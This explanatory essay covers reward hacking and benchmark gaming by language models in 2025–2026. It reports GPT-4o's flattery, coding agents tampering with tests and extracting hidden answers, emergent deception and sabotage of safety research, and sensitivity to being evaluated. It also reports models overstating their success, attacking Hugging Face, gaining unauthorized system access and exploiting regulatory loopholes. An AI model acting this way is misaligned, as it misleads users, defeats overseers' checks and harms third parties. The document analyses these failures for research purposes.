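OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, some from private code. An initial check found that leaks were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the tasks separately identified 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

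A model that scores 80.3 percent fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review identified as broken. Some of those tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The score could therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others, and subtracting the broken tasks from the total would not correct it.

Keeping questions secret protects a benchmark from leaks, but not from bad grading. Zhang, Da and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k, promising to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if open models reached 95 percent. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the company the questions, so the team kept some extra problems in reserve. The Arena constantly receives new questions, but 7.3 percent of a sample of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word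 in January.

OpenAI favours benchmarks whose tasks experts write privately, to reduce leaks and bad grading. In its GDPval benchmark, specialists in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. This costs much more than collecting old software repairs and running their tests, and the reviewers can still make mistakes.

A company can still test 27 models and publish one score, even when the questions are private and the grading is better. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result, including those of unreleased variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once. Kaggle solves the problem by revealing the private score only after the competition has ended. With that method, a company that releases several models a year would need a new hidden test for each one.

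## 2025–2026: Language models that exploit their graders

In 2022 Gao and colleagues set aside the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which another agent exploits the proxy for its own goal. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. By 2025 developers were training far stronger models to write and run programs, often graded by another program. Some of those models tampered with the tests or looked up the answers instead of solving the tasks. In one well-known failure that year, a model told people what they liked to hear, which required no such skill.

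### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and it had begun withdrawing it by April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

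Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.15. The candid answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, so training makes flattery more common. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the candid answer still leading by 0.25.

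OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before releasing it. The results generally looked good, but none of the required tests measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. However, such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward, so a model that earns approval through flattery will also do well in them.

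Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Campbell had advised evaluators to distrust numbers that conflict with staff's judgements, and OpenAI came to nearly the same conclusion. It said it would be more critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

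The episode is better evidence of a gap between what people approve of and what serves them than of a true reward that rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' gold reward model could not capture that gap. OpenAI published no measurements from different stages of training, so the episode doesn't show whether the thumbs signal helped at first or did harm from the start.

In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company had built a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so models could learn the habit without understanding the grader. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of the resulting answers, which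 spread the habit.

### Models that cheat on programming tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were gaming its tasks. Rogero reproduces the results of an experiment in which METR varied the instructions for a task that involved speeding up a program that trains other models.

| Instruction added to the task | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
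|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The instructions made little difference. The rate was highest when METR asked for the intended methods, but a gap of 15 points could be chance if METR tried each version only a few dozen times. A vague objective does not easily explain the high rates, because METR told the model plainly what it wanted. The CoastRunners agent that circled in the lagoon had only the score to learn from.

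Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some evidence of whether they understood what the user wanted. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" during training, and reports that some models mentioned an instruction not to cheat and then cheated. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The evidence is less clear in a benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, where 72 percent of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, but the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. People can also talk themselves into a shortcut, so such a rationale isn't an admission of cheating.

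High rates of gaming continued in 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode test in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks. The coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and later dropped. That model classified 63 percent of the successful repairs as the result of finding a known solution. Whether this is cheating depends on the goal, since an employer might be glad if a programmer found an existing repair, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the model can work out a repair for itself.

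These figures come from tests that researchers reported because the gaming was striking, and each uses a different definition of gaming, so they can't be averaged into a general rate. METR (2026) also warns that a task's wording and the surrounding instructions can change how often a model cheats.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a disallowed strategy. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

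| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may be too harsh because it implies that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it didn't demonstrate. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the result depends more on how cheating is counted than on what the model did honestly. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far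 beyond those of its rivals.

This is the damage to the indicator that Campbell described, but the pressure did not come from METR's score. Nobody had trained GPT-5.6 Sol on that score, and a poor result would have had no consequences for the model. It probably learned to cheat on tests during training and then did the same on METR's, much as a police officer who had learned to manipulate the clearance rate in one job might do so in the next.

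### Misbehaviour beyond the tests

Successful gaming earns reward, so training makes it more likely. In a study published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic let models learn to game their rewards during reinforcement learning and then examined how they behaved elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary, learning to game rewards drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

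Anthropic then tried to correct the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked only by chatting with the model would have thought the problem was solved. Good behaviour in conversation had become a proxy for overall safety, and training had improved the proxy more than it improved safety.

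A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developers told the model that gaming the reward was acceptable. The model could still game the tests, but doing so no longer broke its instructions, and the wider misbehaviour decreased. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is rewarded for breaking them, but not when it is rewarded for something it has permission to do. However, researchers don't have a good understanding of why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it. Its developers recommend it as one protection among several.

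*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, suggests a related explanation: a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and can then apply the same approach to other evaluators, including those that look for deception. This would explain why the misbehaviour spreads, but it doesn't by itself explain why permission to game the tests should reduce it.

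Anthropic's result resembles the second part of Campbell's law, about damage to the process itself. In the study, a reward meant to make the model better at programming also made it less trustworthy at other work, and correcting the test scores would not have undone that.

The damage happens differently, however, than in Campbell's examples, where people damaged the process because doing so raised the indicator. Police officers bargained for confessions because each one improved the clearance rate. Sabotaging safety research does not raise a score on a coding test. It was a side effect of what the model had learned, and Campbell's law does not predict it. The law does not suggest inoculation as a remedy either. If a police chief told officers that false confessions were acceptable, the clearance rate would be no more accurate, and innocent people would still have criminal records.

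### Gaming regulations

Regulations resemble reward functions in some ways. They set thresholds and exceptions that officials can check, but leave much of their purpose unstated. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to do well under a set of rules would find loopholes in them.

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes officials had since closed or tried to close, and removed the corrections. One involves the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new company that then files for bankruptcy. Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 are versions of those set in invented worlds.

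The policy, an open model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second language model works out which actions the plan involves, calculates their consequences from a fixed description of the simulated world, and gives the outcome a score. A plan that breaks the rules earns nothing. Any other plan earns

reward = e + q

where e is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how the plan ranks among others from the same round. A record-breaking plan at the top of its group therefore earns 2, and an ordinary legal plan in the middle earns 1. After each round, the researchers add a new rule that closes any loophole the model has successfully used, so it has to find another.

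The trained model was not asked to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61 percent of those that officials had later closed in the historical rules. About 91 percent of the strategies it found matched one of the officials' corrections. Existing safeguards did little to prevent this, because models tend to refuse openly harmful requests but rarely object to maximizing an outcome.

But the untrained model found nearly as many loopholes. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same total number of plans from it in a single batch, without feedback, those plans covered 54 percent of the historical loopholes, about seven percentage points less than with training. Many of these loopholes had appeared in news reports, so some may have been in the model's pretraining data. The added rules could also have helped the trained model, since a list of recently closed loopholes is a strong hint about where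 to look. But an untrained model given the same growing list found only 43 percent, so hints alone don't explain the result.

The planted and fictional loopholes are a better test of discovery. About a third of the distinct strategies the trained model found in these systems matched no loophole the researchers knew of. Liu and colleagues treat this as a measure of novelty, but a strategy can also fail to match because it wouldn't work. On a scale from 1 to 4, another language model rated the strategies' feasibility at an average of 2.2 for the planted loopholes and 1.9 for the fictional ones. Human annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions about whether a strategy matched a known loophole and agreed with 93, so the match rates are more trustworthy than the count of new loopholes.

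New rules often closed only a shallow version of a loophole, and the model then found subtler ones. This cycle of repairs and new exploits did not settle down. Britain's banks had gone through one round of it with the corset. Liu and colleagues also found that the model tended to discover loopholes in roughly the order in which officials had historically closed them, and that it found some that reformers had proposed to close but had not. A legislature could use such a model to check a draft law before passing it, though the model would be just as useful to a company that wanted to get around the law.

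### Rates in 2026

Tasks that have no honest solution measure gaming more cleanly, because a model that passes must have cheated. They probably overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where they can also solve the task honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two such tests.

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
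|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to game the test | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Graphical interface, with an instruction not to game the test | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less often in every row and responded much more to the instruction. When given the instruction, Opus 4.6 gamed slightly less often in coding but more often on the graphical tasks. This fits METR's 2025 finding that asking a model not to cheat was unreliable, and suggests that it was becoming more reliable by 2026.

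However, a falling rate of detected cheating doesn't by itself show whether a model has learned to behave or to avoid detection. In June METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because a company that detects this kind of misbehaviour would probably also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a later model showed far less cheating, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

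OpenAI made a similar point about its own results in September, when it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on a newer model, to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of its evaluations it had built after training, and so could not have trained the model on, even accidentally. Test results are also harder to trust if a model suspects that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis found such awareness influencing Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for its recent predecessors.

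Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game more. Rogero collects several comparisons with different results. Cursor's found that more capable models generally game more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same, except among Claude models, while the SpecBench benchmark found that more capable models gamed less. The kind of task may matter more than the model. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start gaming on harder variants. More tasks are easy for a stronger model, which would lower its rate of gaming on a fixed test, but its users will also give it harder work.

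The consequences of reward hacking have grown more clearly than its frequency. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The same month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove the training tasks that encourage hacking.

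### Adversaries or products of selection

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial failure requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's. A model can game a test without having any goal, so whether adversarial failures have now occurred depends on what counts as an adversary.

Wang and colleagues attribute all reward hacking to one process. Developers compress what they want into a score that is the same for very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and inventing an argument that looks like one. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. On this account, padded answers and rewritten tests have the same origin and differ mainly in what the model is able to do. The model doesn't need to be adversarial at the start, although they think it can come to treat its evaluator as something to manipulate.

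Some cases clearly involve no adversary. Rogero includes a network that had no more of a goal than Krcah's falling poles did. Researchers had trained it to recognize pneumonia in chest scans, but it partly learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

Unlike Charles Ofria's digital organisms, coding agents can change their approach during a single attempt. The organisms also behaved differently under inspection, but that behavior took many generations of mutation and selection to evolve. When developers block one way of cheating, a language model may look for another without further training. Rogero reports that models that could not find leaked answers in one place searched others. This looks like the pursuit of a goal, at least while the task lasts.

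A trained habit could look much the same, though. A model that has earned reward in thousands of tasks by trying one route after another will keep doing so, even when some routes are forbidden. Either explanation could fit the attack on Hugging Face. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months beforehand, and OpenAI continued to train them after it found out. Training may well have rewarded the general behaviour behind the attack, even though the attack itself was new.

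A more direct test is to change what a model has learned about its grader while keeping the task the same. A model that has only learned particular tricks should keep using them, while one that aims at a high score should change its behaviour to suit the new grader, even when the user wants something else. OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research published such an experiment in July 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model on statements about what users and developers want and what the grading algorithm rewards, then gave it tasks in which human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training progressed.

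That is the best evidence so far for an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and it fits their cobra model, in which a payment adds the regulator's proxy to whatever the agent already wanted. It also shows that the two explanations are compatible, since ordinary selection for reward made the model favour the grader. However, the result covers only one model, o3, which was more than a year old by then, and it doesn't show that the model had any lasting goal beyond the score.

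Another useful test would be whether models stop gaming when nothing scores them, as they should if they aim only at scores. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In nearly 2 percent of the sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. This might be a habit left over from training, but the sessions don't settle the question, because a user who reads a report and approves the work is also a kind of grader. Researchers could test for a habit by comparing sessions in which the user will review the result with otherwise identical ones in which nobody will.

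The answer affects what developers should do. If gaming consists of learned tricks, developers should be able to gradually eliminate it by repairing the tests on which models learned them. But if models pursue the score itself, they will look for a new weakness after each repair, as the model in Liu and colleagues' simulations did. Some evidence supports each possibility. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce gaming, but the coding agents kept searching after developers had blocked one route, which suggests that repairs alone will not end it.
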